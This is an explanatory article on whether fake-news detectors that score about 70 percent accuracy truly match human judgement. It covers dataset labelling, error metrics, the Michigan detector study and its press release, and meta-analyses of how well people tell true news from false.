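# Is 70 percent accuracy human-level fake-news detection, and what does the claim leave out?

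## What does it mean to say that a detector is as accurate as a human?

A fake-news detector is a computer program that labels a news item fake or true, or gives the probability that it is fake. Interest in such programs grew after the 2016 US presidential election. In *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, Allcott and Gentzkow (2017) counted 156 false election stories from the three months before the vote, which Facebook users had shared about 38 million times. Fact-checkers cannot read everything that circulates on that scale, so researchers began to build detectors.

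Some of these detectors are said to match people because they classify about 70 percent of articles correctly, and people in experiments score roughly the same. The University of Michigan's press announcement *Fake news detector algorithm works better than a human* (2018) put the claim in its headline. The claim's meaning depends on which stories count as fake, who decided that, and what kinds of errors make up the other 30 percent.

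### Which stories count as fake

Researchers who use the term "fake news" strictly mean fabricated stories. Allcott and Gentzkow define it as articles that are "intentionally and verifiably false, and could mislead readers". The word "intentionally" excludes honest mistakes, such as the report that a bust of Martin Luther King Jr. had disappeared from Trump's Oval Office. "Verifiably" excludes conspiracy theories that nobody can prove or disprove. The definition also excludes slanted reports that contain no outright falsehood and satire that readers are unlikely to take for fact. It does cover satire that could mislead readers. In July 2016, a site that called itself a "fantasy news website" reported that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump for president. The disclaimer was on a different page from the story, and some people believed the headline.

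In *The science of fake news*, Lazer, Baum and colleagues (2018) focus on the publisher. They describe fake news as copying the form of journalism but lacking its editorial process and intent, so they would measure how common it is by counting publishers rather than individual stories.

Others use the term "fake news" much more loosely. Tandoc, Lim and Ling (2017), in *Defining "Fake News"*, reviewed 34 academic articles and found six meanings, including propaganda and advertising. The most common was satire, as in television mock-news programmes, which they would not call fake news. Most specialists agree. When Altay and colleagues (2023) polled 150 academics for *A survey of expert views on misinformation*, 77 percent said that satire is not misinformation, the wider term for false or misleading information. The same experts split by discipline on hyperpartisan headlines, which 64 percent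 of psychologists but 23 percent of political scientists counted as misinformation. Singapore's Media Literacy Council had to apologise for presenting satire as fake news in an education campaign (*Lawful but Awful*, 2025).

These choices affect test scores. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) surveyed the field in *Yesterday's News* and found that some datasets class satire as fake and others do not. A program that labels a story from *The Onion* fake is therefore right by the rules of some datasets but probably wrong under Allcott and Gentzkow's definition.

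### Who decides

Every test of a detector needs labels, the verdicts counted as correct. A detector's accuracy is how often its verdicts match those labels, so if the labels are unreliable, the accuracy figure is poor evidence of how well the detector tells true news from false.

Verhoeven and colleagues distinguish three levels of labelling. A fact-checker can examine one claim, an expert can judge a whole article, or a rating organisation can score a publisher, with each of its articles inheriting that score. Each level is cheaper and noisier than the one before. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021) reports that many datasets use site ratings because article labels are slow and costly to produce. One widely used collection, *NELA-GT-2018* (2019), takes its labels from eight outside sources, including NewsGuard, whose journalists rate news sites for credibility and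 transparency.

Label noise can be large. Allcott and Gentzkow worked with a list of fake-news sites on which just over half of the articles appeared to be false. A dataset that labelled every article on those sites fake would mislabel nearly half of them, and a detector that correctly recognised the true ones would have those answers counted as errors.

Claim labels have a different weakness, because a sentence taken out of context may be impossible to judge. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, give the example "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can check without knowing which senator. They had eight experts and an AI system grade samples from 29 claim datasets. Each of the nine graders found that at least half of the claims could not be assessed without looking up evidence. The team also reviewed a detector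 built on OpenAI's GPT-4 with web search, rereading answers that the labels had marked wrong. On one dataset, the reasoning was valid in 55 of 100 such cases. In one of them, the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated a statement false because it came with a fake video, but the test item did not mention any video. Measured accuracy can therefore understate how good a detector is, as well as overstate it.

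Dataset builders often leave out doubtful cases. For the Polish dataset *POLygraph* (2024), two annotators judged each of 998 press articles as fake, true or unknown, and the builders kept the 794 that at least one annotator had called fake or true and the other had not contradicted. *Tell Me Who Your Friends Are* (2021) took its reliable sources from those that NewsGuard scored above 90 and its unreliable ones mostly from those below 40, which leaves out much of the middle. Both are sensible ways to get clean labels, but they also remove the items that a detector, or a person, would presumably find hardest. Collections of known fakes probably also lean towards the obvious, because more believable falsehoods are harder for anyone to spot, as *False memories to fake news* (2026) points out.

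### What a detector looks at

Style-reading detectors work from the text alone. They count features such as punctuation marks, long words and emotional vocabulary, and learn which patterns go with the fake label. The Michigan detector is of this kind. *A Survey of Fake News* (Zhou and Zafarani, 2018) traces the idea to a hypothesis in forensic psychology that accounts of real experience differ in style and quality from invented ones. These detectors are attractive because they can judge a story too new for anyone to have checked, but they have no information about whether the events took place. Results vary a good deal. In *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (Potthast et al., 2017), style separated hyperpartisan from mainstream articles with 75 percent accuracy, but fake from real ones with only 55 percent.

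Source-rating detectors rate the outlet and apply that rating to its articles. A cautious reader does something similar when a web address looks unfamiliar. The method takes little work, since one rating covers thousands of articles, but it fails when the publisher is new or changing. It also cannot distinguish a reputable paper's one false story from its other stories.

Evidence-checking detectors pull out the main claims and compare them with something external. Older versions consult a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between people, places and things, and test whether the claim follows from it, as *Fake News Detection on Social Media* (2017) describes. Newer ones have a language model search the web and weigh what it finds. This comes closest to what a fact-checker does, and it has the fact-checker's problem with breaking news: the evidence may not exist yet. (Zhou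 and Zafarani add a further family, detectors that track how a story spreads, which must wait for it to spread.)

Detecting fake news is different from detecting text written by AI. A program that recognises machine writing identifies how a text was produced, not whether it is true, since a person can write a lie and a language model can write an accurate match report. The two problems are related because language models let a forger imitate the style of credible outlets, as Aïmeur, Brassard and Sallami (2025) warn in *Too Focused on Accuracy to Notice the Fallout*. This removes some of the clues that style-based detectors use.

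### What 70 percent leaves open

Suppose a test contains 100 articles, 50 fake and 50 true. The share of fakes, here 50 percent, is the prevalence. Each verdict has one of four outcomes, and two imaginary detectors could distribute them like this:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Fake article labelled fake (hit) | 45 | 25 |
| Fake article labelled true (miss) | 5 | 25 |
| True article labelled fake (false alarm) | 25 | 5 |
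| True article labelled true (correct clearance) | 25 | 45 |
| **Accuracy** | 70% | 70% |
| **Recall** | 90% | 50% |
| **Specificity** | 50% | 90% |
| **Precision** | 64% | 83% |

Accuracy is the share of all 100 articles that the detector labels correctly, which is 45 + 25 = 70 for A and 25 + 45 = 70 for B. Recall is the share of fake articles that it labels fake, and specificity is the share of true articles that it labels true. Precision is the share of the articles it labels fake that really are fake, which is 45 out of 70 for A and 25 out of 30 for B.

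When half the articles are fake, accuracy is the average of recall (the percentage of fakes caught) and specificity (the percentage of true stories left unflagged). Any two figures that add up to 140 therefore give 70 percent accuracy, even for a detector that catches every fake but also flags 60 percent of the true stories. Detector A catches 90 percent of the fakes but flags half of the true stories, so a platform that let it delete articles would lose half of its true news. A might serve well as a first filter for human fact-checkers, who would read 70 articles out of every 100 and miss only five fakes. Detector B catches half of the fakes and flags 10 percent of the true stories. It would suit a platform where false accusations matter more than missed fakes, though one in six of its warnings would still be wrong.

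Real detectors differ in the same way, though less starkly. *Automatic Detection of Fake News* (Pérez-Rosas, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind the Michigan announcement, reports results for classifiers trained on punctuation alone. On one dataset, accuracy was 71 percent, with recall of 76 percent and specificity of 66 percent. On the other, accuracy was 70 percent, but recall was 63 percent and specificity 77 percent.

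Precision also depends on how common fakes are, so both detectors' figures would fall steeply in a news feed where fakes are rare. The Pulitzer Center cites an estimate that fabricated news makes up 0.15 percent of Americans' daily media consumption.

An accuracy figure also means little without the share of fake articles in the test set. If half the articles are fake, a coin toss gets 50 percent right on average, and so does a program that labels everything fake. A score of 70 percent on that test is two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect. On a test with 90 true articles and 10 fake ones, a program that labels everything true scores 90 percent without catching a single fake.

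Cohen's kappa is a statistic that makes this correction for chance. Researchers use it mostly to measure how far two people agree when they label the same items:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two people would agree if each assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If both people call half the items fake, they would agree on 50 percent by chance, so an observed agreement of 70 percent gives a kappa of (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40. The two human judges in the Michigan study agreed on 70 percent of the articles in one dataset, for a kappa of 0.38. The *POLygraph* annotators, who had three labels to choose from, had a kappa of 0.42. Agreement of 70 percent on what is fake is therefore a good deal weaker than it sounds.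 Two people who agree may also both be wrong, because they may share the same mistakes.

The formula works just as well for measuring agreement between a detector and the labels. The program that calls everything true gets a kappa of 0, as it should. But detectors A and B both get 0.40 even though they make different errors, so kappa corrects for lucky agreement without showing which errors a detector makes.

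### From a score to a recommendation

Spelled out, the reasoning behind "human-level" has four steps:

1. The detector labels about 70 percent of items correctly.
2. People label about 70 percent of items correctly.
3. So the detector is as good as a person at telling fake news from true.
4. So the detector is ready for use.

The detector's score measures its accuracy on one set of items with one set of labels. Treating the score as a general property of the detector requires evidence that it holds for other publishers and later events.

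Comparing a detector with people requires a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same task. That score also depends on whether the judges were volunteers or professional fact-checkers, whether they saw the same articles as the detector, and whether they could look anything up. A person who must judge a short excerpt without a search engine works under the same constraints as a detector that judges articles by their style, and can't check the story as people normally would.

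Even if both scores are correct, they don't show that the detector and people perform equally well, because the people might err like A and the detector like B. A fair comparison needs recall and specificity for each, and should check whether they misjudge the same articles. If they misjudge different articles, neither can simply replace the other, but the two together might do better than either alone, an advantage of the detector that the claim of equality leaves out.

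Whether a detector is ready to deploy is a separate question from whether it matches human accuracy. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues concluded only that their best accuracies were "comparable to human ability to spot fake content", and said nothing about deployment. Osman, in *How close are we to an accurate AI fake news detector?*, suggests a standard of about 90 percent recall with false alarms on about 10 percent of true items, which neither A nor B meets. Aïmeur and colleagues doubt that any such figure settles the question, and describe an imaginary detector with over 95 percent accuracy that is biased against non-Western outlets and that some governments use to censor their opponents. Conversely, a detector that scores below people might still be useful if it is only used to choose which of ten thousand articles a fact-checker should open first.

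## Where does the 70 percent figure come from?

The Michigan headline is based on a comparison between one classifier and two volunteers. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues described the comparison in a 2017 preprint, then presented a revised paper, with a larger dataset and a different top score, at a computational linguistics conference in August 2018. The university's announcement put figures from different parts of this work side by side.

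### The two datasets

Earlier researchers had mostly trained detectors on satire or on material from fact-checking sites. The Michigan team thought neither was ideal, because humour and absurdity set satire apart and fact-checkers deal mainly with politics. Real examples of fabricated news were hard to collect because they appear and disappear quickly, so the team paid people to write fake stories.

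The dataset started with 240 true stories, 40 each in sports, business, entertainment, politics, technology and education, mostly from large American outlets such as CNN, Fox News and the *New York Times*. The researchers checked each story's source and compared it with other reports, but said they could not be certain every statement in it was true. They cut each story to an excerpt, often its first two or three paragraphs. The excerpts averaged 139 words.

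Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then wrote a false counterpart to each excerpt. Their instructions were to keep the topic, length and names, write like a journalist and avoid anything unrealistic. Only workers in the United States with an approval rating of at least 95 percent could take part, and each could submit one story. The 240 fakes took about five days to collect and averaged 132 words.

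One pair in the preprint concerns the Nintendo Switch. In the true report, the games console goes on sale in March for $299. In the worker's false version, it costs $99 for two months only, and the story ends with a call to "rush out and get yours today". Nobody could work out the right price from the wording, but a program can detect features such as the false version's advertising tone and its use of "it's" for "its".

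For the second dataset, the team looked for fakes already in circulation. They chose celebrity gossip from magazines and websites such as *People*, *Entertainment Weekly* and Radar Online, and checked the claims against GossipCop and other sources. The distinction between fake and true is unclear in this material. One story the team labelled fake, about a star's supposed affair, quotes her representatives as saying there was "no truth whatsoever" to the reports.

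The celebrity stories also came in pairs. At first, the stories in some pairs differed by little more than a "not". For example, one headline reported a fight between Jennifer Aniston and her husband, and the other denied it. The team replaced true stories of this kind with differently worded ones, such as a report that the couple had enjoyed dinner on the date of the alleged fight. This added variety but removed the pairs in which a detector that relies on writing style would have had the fewest cues. The preprint's version contained 100 fake stories, averaging 399 words, and 100 true ones, averaging 709.

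### How the detector worked

The team turned each article into a list of numbers, called features. Some represented single words and two-word phrases, weighted more heavily if they were frequent in the article but rare in the rest of the collection. Others counted eleven types of punctuation. A dictionary program called LIWC measured the proportion of words in categories such as positive emotion or certainty. Readability features included counts of long words, syllables and paragraphs, along with scores from standard formulas for reading difficulty. A parser identified the grammatical constructions in each sentence. In total, there were 2,131 features for the crowd-written set and 2,751 for the celebrity set.

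The classifier was a linear support vector machine. It gives every feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and labels the article fake if the total falls on one side of a threshold. Training finds the weights that leave the widest possible gap between the fake and the true examples, while allowing some examples to fall on the wrong side.

The researchers scored the detector using five-fold cross-validation. They divided a dataset into five parts, trained the detector on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served once as the test. Each test therefore used articles that the detector had not trained on, but they came from the same collection as the training articles and had been written or selected in the same way.

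All the features together gave 74 percent accuracy on the crowd-written set and 73 percent on the celebrity set, with errors split almost evenly between fake and true stories. Readability features alone did better on the crowd-written set, with 78 percent accuracy, 84 percent recall and 72 percent specificity. On the celebrity set, their accuracy was 50 percent, no better than chance.

That contrast suggests that the detector had picked up a difference between amateur and professional prose. The team thought its paid workers had imitated journalistic style well, but measures of reading difficulty still classified 78 percent of the stories correctly, so some difference had presumably survived. The celebrity fakes came from professional publications, and in those stories the difference was gone.

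### The human test

Two unpaid volunteers judged every article in both datasets. They saw the articles in random order and labelled each one "Fake" or "Legitimate" according to their own impression. They reported having come across fewer than 5 percent of the stories before.

| | Crowd-written set (480 articles) | Celebrity set (200 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 71% | 80% |
| Second annotator | 70% | 77% |
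| Detector, all features | 74% | 73% |

The detector outperformed humans on fake articles written for the study but did worse than them on fake articles already in circulation. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues described the first result as outperforming humans on "more serious and diverse news sources". That description fits only the true half of the dataset, which came from outlets such as CNN. Mechanical Turk workers wrote the false half.

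Both margins are small given the number of articles. If a judge is right with probability p on each of n articles, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). On the crowd-written set, this is √(0.74 × 0.26/480), or about 2.0 percentage points, for the detector and about 2.1 for the first annotator. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, or about 2.9 points. The detector's lead of 3 points is about one standard error, and researchers usually want two before they rule out luck. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from roughly 3 points behind the annotator to 9 points ahead.

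The evidence for the annotators' lead on the celebrity stories is hardly stronger. The first annotator beat the detector by 7 points, or 1.7 standard errors, and the second by 4 points, or 0.9. The evidence that the gap between annotators and detector differs across the datasets is slightly better. Relative to the detector, the first annotator did 10 points better on celebrity stories than on crowd-written ones, which is nearly two standard errors.

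This calculation assumes that each judge saw different articles, but they all judged the same ones. A better test would count the articles that only the detector got right and those that only the annotator got right. If the detector and the annotators tended to misjudge the same articles, that test would be more sensitive, and a 3-point lead would be stronger evidence of a real difference. The test requires the individual verdicts, and the preprint gives only totals.

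The other weakness is that there were only two annotators, which more articles would not have fixed. The standard errors reflect chance in the choice of articles but not how much people differ from one another. Experiments with hundreds or thousands of lay participants are a much better guide to what people in general can do.

The detector and the annotators also worked under different conditions. In each round of cross-validation, the detector trained on 384 labelled articles from the crowd-written set, so it could learn how these particular fakes differed from these particular true stories. The annotators had no labelled examples and had to rely on their general sense of what fake news looks like. However, they could draw on what they knew about the world, and because they judged the whole collection, they saw both versions of each story. Someone who read in one article that the Switch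 would cost $299 and in another that it would cost $99 had good reason to suspect one of them.

The two annotators agreed on 70 percent of the crowd-written set, more than they would have if their errors were independent. With accuracies of 71 and 70 percent, independent judges would both be right on 49.7 percent of articles (0.71 × 0.70) and both wrong on 8.7 percent (0.29 × 0.30), so they would agree on about 58 percent. To agree on 70 percent, the annotators must both have been right on about 55.5 percent and both wrong on about 14.5 percent. They therefore both misjudged about 70 articles, compared with the 42 or so expected from independent errors.

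Both annotators were wrong on roughly 15 percent of the articles, perhaps because those articles were unusually convincing fakes or unusually odd true stories. A shared habit of answering "Legitimate" when in doubt would have the same effect, and we can't tell which explanation is right without the annotators' recall and specificity. At least one annotator was right on the remaining 85 percent or so, so a pair of readers who could somehow tell which of them to believe would have easily beaten the detector.

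### Moving the detector from one dataset to the other

The researchers also tested whether the detector worked on material unlike its training data. They first trained it on five of the six topics in the crowd-written set and tested it on the sixth. With all features, accuracy was between 75 and 85 percent, so switching to a new topic did not visibly reduce it. With readability features alone, accuracy ranged from 51 percent on sports and 53 percent on business to 90 percent on technology and 91 percent on politics. Each topic had only 80 articles, so these figures are rough.

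Oddly, the all-features scores on unseen topics are mostly higher than the 74 percent from ordinary cross-validation. The pairing of the stories may explain this. If the researchers split the articles at random, the training set would often contain the true version of a fake story in the test set, with many of the same words but the opposite label, which could mislead the detector. Holding out a whole topic avoids this by keeping each pair together. If this is right, 74 percent slightly understates how well the detector could recognise this kind of fake.

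When the team trained the detector on the crowd-written set and tested it on celebrity stories, it was 51 percent accurate, whether it used readability features or all features. It labelled almost every story true. For the fake stories, the preprint reports F1 scores of 0.06 and 0.08 respectively. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and these scores work out at three or four fakes caught out of 100.

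LIWC's word categories transferred better from the crowd-written stories to the celebrity ones, with 61 percent accuracy, compared with 67 percent for a detector trained on celebrity stories. Some overlap in vocabulary may account for this. In both datasets, the true stories used more words related to insight, and the fakes used more positive words. But the celebrity fakes also used more "I" and more words for seeing and hearing, while the crowd-written fakes used more words about certainty, the present and the future. Detectors trained on celebrity stories and tested on crowd-written ones were 56 to 61 percent accurate, depending on the features.

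Pérez-Rosas and colleagues considered two explanations for the losses. Deception might leave different traces in different kinds of news, or they might have carried over features that were useless in the new setting, as readability was for gossip. To find out which, they repeated the test with the features that suited the target dataset. Accuracy still reached only 61 percent in each direction, and they concluded that the traces differ.

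Some of the traces in the crowd-written set may have nothing to do with deception. Gautam and Jerripothula (2020), in *SGG*, built a detector for the same data from the writing aid Grammarly and other tools, assuming that people who spread fake news write poor English. Grammarly also produces a plagiarism score. In the pair of articles whose scores they print, the true one scores 90 and the fake one scores 0. This difference is expected, because the true excerpts were copied from published news and the fakes had never appeared anywhere. A detector could use it to get excellent results on the benchmark but would be useless against a fake already circulating on many websites.

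Mihalcea, who led the project, has defended commissioned fakes as realistic. She said in the University of Michigan announcement that most real fakes are also written quickly for money. That may well be true of the political fabrications of 2016, but the celebrity set does not represent those. The transfer test shows only that what the detector learned from the crowd workers' articles was almost useless on gossip.

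More powerful programs have scored higher but have not closed this gap. In *A Deep Learning Approach for Automatic Detection of Fake News* (2020), Saikh, De and colleagues replaced the hand-picked features with a neural network that processes each word in context. They used the revised celebrity set, which had grown to 250 fake and 250 true stories.

| Detector | Crowd-written only | Celebrity only | Trained on crowd-written, tested on celebrity | Trained on celebrity, tested on crowd-written |
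|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, preprint, all features | 74% | 73% | 51% | 56% |
| Michigan's revised version, as Gautam and Jerripothula give it | 74% | 76% | 52% | 65% |
| Saikh and colleagues, best model | 83% | 79% | 54% | 69% |

(Later papers differ slightly on the revised version. *Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals* (2023) puts the losses at 34.2 and 13.5 percent, which would make the transfer scores 50 and 64 percent.)

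The same 2023 paper cites results for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, which reached an F1 score of 0.99 on the crowd-written set and 0.82 on the celebrity set. Its performance fell by 40 percent when it was moved from one set to the other. It is hard to believe that RoBERTa tells true from false far better than people do, as the press headline's logic would imply. The text of the Nintendo story does not contain the right price, so a program that sorts such stories almost perfectly has probably either learned to recognise who wrote them or memorised the published originals in its earlier training.

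The celebrity stories have remained a more useful test than the crowd-written ones. *RAAR* (2026) uses them in its experiments because OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-Chat did comparatively badly on them in a search for difficult material. People detected the celebrity fakes more easily than the crowd-written ones, but machines have mostly done worse on them, so whether people or machines do better depends largely on the dataset.

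### What the announcement made of it

In 2018 the university announced that the system had "successfully found fakes up to 76 percent of the time", compared with a human success rate of 70 percent. The best score in the preprint had been 78 percent, for readability features on the crowd-written set, whose fakes were commissioned. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues gave 76 percent instead in the abstract of the published paper. According to Saikh and colleagues, the published scores were 74 percent on the crowd-written set and 76 percent on the enlarged celebrity set, so the top score now came from the set whose fakes were found online.

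The announcement also attributes the 76 percent to news from the web, but the 70 percent is the second annotator's score on the crowd-written set. On celebrity stories, the preprint's annotators scored 80 and 77 percent, slightly better than the detector's 76. That comparison is not exact, because the annotators judged the smaller collection of 200 stories. On the crowd-written set, the detector is ahead, with 74 percent to the annotators' 71 and 70. The headline's six-point lead comes from comparing the machine's score on one dataset with a human score on the other.

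The announcement's wording also changes the measure. Finding fakes 76 percent of the time describes recall, the share of fake stories caught, but 76 percent was the detector's accuracy on fake and true stories together. The announcement also leaves out false alarms. If accuracy and recall were both 76 percent on balanced data, the detector would wrongly flag 24 percent of true stories.

The most misleading part may be the order of events. In the announcement, the team has crowd workers write fakes, ends up with 500 stories, trains an algorithm on them and "finally" turns it on real and fake news from the web, with 76 percent success. This sounds like a detector that learned from commissioned fakes and then proved itself on real ones. The team did run that experiment, and the result was 51 percent in the preprint and 52 percent in the revised version. The 76 percent came from training and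 testing on celebrity stories. (The figure of 500 belongs to the celebrity set too; the crowd-written one had 480.)

Mihalcea's comments in the announcement are more cautious than its headline. She said that a 76 percent success rate "leaves a fairly large margin of error", but that the system could still be valuable alongside humans. She imagined a news site using it to flag suspicious stories for review, or to show readers an estimate of how trustworthy a story or a whole site is. Either way, the site would first have to retrain and test the system on the kind of news it carries.

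### The AI4Trust figure

Another 70 percent figure appeared in 2026 in *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news*, an article that the vaccine alliance Gavi republished from *Knowable Magazine*. The figure comes from AI4Trust, a European research project that builds tools against disinformation. For one tool, the developers gave a language model detailed instructions for spotting 42 common signs of disinformation, such as emotionally manipulative language or hints at a secret group of conspirators. The model agreed with human fact-checkers 70 percent of the time. Georgios Petasis, who led the text analysis, considered this enough to help journalists and fact-checkers flag claims that may be worth investigating.

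The number resembles Michigan's, but it measures agreement between the model and the fact-checker about how a text is written. They could agree that a charity's accurate appeal for famine relief is full of emotional language, or that a false story in the flat tone of a wire report shows none of the 42 signs. Even perfect agreement on the signs would not show how accurately the tool tells true stories from false ones.

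The project's own summary on CORDIS, the European Union's public record of the research it funds, is more modest. It describes a tool that detects 39 signals of disinformation, grouped under six manipulation tactics, in eight languages, and gives a weighted F1 score of about 56 percent. "Weighted" normally means that the score averages the results for the separate signals and counts the common ones more heavily. The two accounts give different numbers of signals, so they may describe different versions of the tool.

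Even a single version could have both 70 percent agreement and an F1 score of 56 percent. Suppose a fact-checker and the model each look for one sign in 100 texts. Each finds it in 34 texts, but only 19 of those are the same. They also agree that 51 texts don't have it, so they agree on 70. The F1 score leaves out the 51 and is calculated from the 19 texts in which both found the sign and the 30 in which only one did: 2 × 19/(2 × 19 + 30) = 0.56. In this example, the model misses 15 of the 34 texts in which the fact-checker found the sign, and the fact-checker would reject 15 of the model's 34 finds.

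AI4Trust's warning system combines the outputs of six AI tools to sort material into triage categories for people to examine, not to give final verdicts. The time this saves a fact-checker depends on how many claims the system flags and how many of those deserve a check, and neither number can be worked out from a 70 percent agreement rate.

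## How accurate are people at telling true news from false?

In the usual experiment on this question, people without fact-checking training see news headlines one at a time and judge whether each is true. Two research teams have pooled the results of dozens of these experiments.

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled the raw answers from 31 experiments in the United States, a total of 256,337 judgments by 11,561 participants. Some experiments asked participants to choose true or false, and others used a rating scale with an even number of points, which the team split at the midpoint. Participants were right 67.87 percent of the time, with similar accuracy on true headlines (68.51 percent) and false ones (67.24 percent). This overall figure is the most direct support for the claim that people are about 70 percent accurate.

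Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, looked beyond the United States. They combined 303 results from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries, although only about 8 percent of the participants lived in Asia or Africa. Many of the experiments had asked for ratings, for example from 1 ("not at all accurate") to 4 ("very accurate"), and different experiments used different scales. To put them all on a common footing, the two researchers calculated Cohen's d:

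d = (mean rating of true news − mean rating of false news) / standard deviation of the ratings

The standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread around their mean. The pooled d was 1.12, so the average true item scored a little more than one standard deviation above the average false item. True items scored higher on average in 298 of the 303 results.

We can't tell from a d of 1.12 what percentage of items people judged correctly. If participants rated most true stories 4 and most false stories 3 on the four-point scale, the gap between the means could produce a large d, even though they had called most of the false stories at least somewhat accurate.

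The two syntheses are easier to compare on experiments where participants could only answer yes or no. For those experiments, Pfänder and Altay's estimates give a d of about 0.91. If people judge the same share p of true and false items correctly, then d = (2p − 1)/√(p(1 − p)), and a d of 0.91 corresponds to an accuracy of about 71 percent. This is close to the American figure of 68 percent, but it isn't fully independent confirmation because the two syntheses probably share some experiments.

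Pfänder and Altay also found that, on average, people doubted true news slightly more than they believed false news (d = 0.32). Sultan and colleagues found no overall bias in either direction. The difference may come partly from the rating scales, since the bias towards scepticism had a d of about 0.5 on four-point scales, 0.2 with yes-or-no answers and practically zero on seven-point scales. The evidence that people can tell true news from false is much stronger than the evidence that they are too sceptical.

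### Discrimination and response bias

Accuracy depends on both a person's skill and any general tendency to favour one answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates the two. It assumes that each headline gives the reader an impression of truthfulness. True headlines make a stronger impression on average, but the strengths of the impressions from true and false headlines form two overlapping bell curves. The reader sets a cut-off and answers "true" to anything above it.

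Discrimination is the distance between the two curves, and response bias depends on where the reader puts the cut-off. A reader who becomes more suspicious raises the cut-off without moving the curves, so they catch more fakes but also reject more true stories.

Researchers usually call the measure of discrimination d′ ("d-prime") and the measure of bias c. In terms of recall (the share of fakes caught) and specificity (the share of true items accepted), they are:

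d′ = z(recall) + z(specificity)

c = ½ × [z(recall) − z(specificity)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is 0.52 and z(0.9) is 1.28. A positive c means a tendency to answer "fake", and a negative c means a tendency to answer "true".

An unbiased judge with 70 percent accuracy has 70 percent recall and 70 percent specificity, which gives a d′ of about 1.05 (0.524 + 0.524) and a c of 0. The imaginary detector A, with 90 percent recall and 50 percent specificity, has a d′ of 1.28 and a c of 0.64. Detector B, with 50 percent recall and 90 percent specificity, has the same d′ and a c of −0.64. All three are right 70 percent of the time on a balanced set, but the two detectors are better than the unbiased judge at telling true from false. Their cut-offs lower their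 accuracy, and with a neutral cut-off either would score 74 percent.

Sultan and colleagues estimated a d′ of 1.19 for their participants and a response bias close to zero. An unbiased judge with 68 percent accuracy would have a d′ of 0.93. The estimate is probably higher because it describes a typical participant and a typical headline, whereas the accuracy figure averages over good and bad judges and over easy and hard headlines, which pulls it towards 50 percent. The bias is close to zero on average, but participants leaned towards "true" in some of the 31 experiments and towards "false" in others.

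A single experiment can have a strong leaning that its overall score conceals. In *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements*, participants recognised 79.2 percent of false items but only 47.2 percent of true ones. The average of the two, 63.2 percent, looks like modest skill spread evenly. (The test had only six items, so all these figures are rough.)

The distinction also changes what counts as improvement. *Bad News* is an online game that teaches players the tricks of people who spread disinformation. *Re-examining the bad news game* reports that when Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the available experiments on it, they found that in all but two cases players became more likely to answer "fake" but no better at telling fake from true. This change would have looked like an improvement in a study that tested players only on false headlines.

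### Why scores range from 53 to 80 percent

One of the lowest accuracy figures, 53 percent, comes from *Human Brains Can't Detect Fake News* (Arisoy, Mandal and Saxena, 2022). Nineteen people, mostly students and university staff, read 40 articles while a headset recorded their brains' electrical activity. They did barely better than chance, and the recordings showed no reliable difference between fake and real articles.

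The paper's title is far too general for this evidence. Participants had 30 seconds to read each article as plain text, without its source or pictures. The team also labelled all articles from mainstream sites as real and all articles from sites on lists of fake-news outlets as fake, so some answers marked wrong may have been correct.

In *User Perceptions of Automatic Fake News Detection*, Tafur and Sarkar (2023) tested 40 participants on news items that the researchers could verify individually. Participants read a headline and one paragraph for each item, and were right 60.5 percent of the time when they had no advice from a simulated detector. Tafur and Sarkar cite an earlier experiment in which people scored 62 percent with a headline and image but 53 percent with only an extract from the article. More text does not necessarily help, perhaps because headlines and pictures contain many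 of the clues people use.

*Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* (Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues, 2023) reports accuracy at the high end of the range. Its 500 American participants each judged 140 headlines and correctly identified 78.9 percent of the true ones and 81.3 percent of the false ones. The researchers described the task as relatively easy.

Researchers sometimes choose test items of middling difficulty, which affects how well people score. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic*, Bertolotti, Catellani and colleagues (2026) tested a representative sample of 3,025 Italians, who classified 70 percent of headlines correctly. The team had first tried out its headlines on volunteers, who got between 57 and 95 percent right, depending on the headline. It kept those that between 50 and 75 percent of the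 volunteers had classified correctly and rewrote the rest to bring them into that range. This made a score near 70 percent likely, so the result gives the usual figure less support than it seems to. The differences between topics are more informative. Average accuracy was 73 percent on the war in Ukraine, 70 percent on climate change and 67 percent on vaccination.

Researchers usually take false headlines from fact-checking sites and true ones from mainstream outlets, so their tests contain few half-right or disputed stories. Pfänder and Altay found three studies that avoided this by collecting headlines from news outlets as they appeared and having fact-checkers or the researchers judge them soon afterwards. The 10,170 participants, all American, were worse at telling true from false than the average in the synthesis, and they tended to believe too much. Three studies are not many, but they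 suggest that the usual choice of headlines makes people look more skilled and more sceptical than they would be with fresh news.

Time pressure makes a smaller difference. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022), 760 Americans judged headlines formatted as Facebook posts. Those with no time limit were right 72.7 percent of the time. Those who had six seconds per headline, slightly less than the typical person took in a pilot study, were right 69.6 percent of the time. The time limit made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones but barely changed their overall tendency to call headlines true or false. Here too, the researchers had removed the easiest and hardest headlines beforehand.

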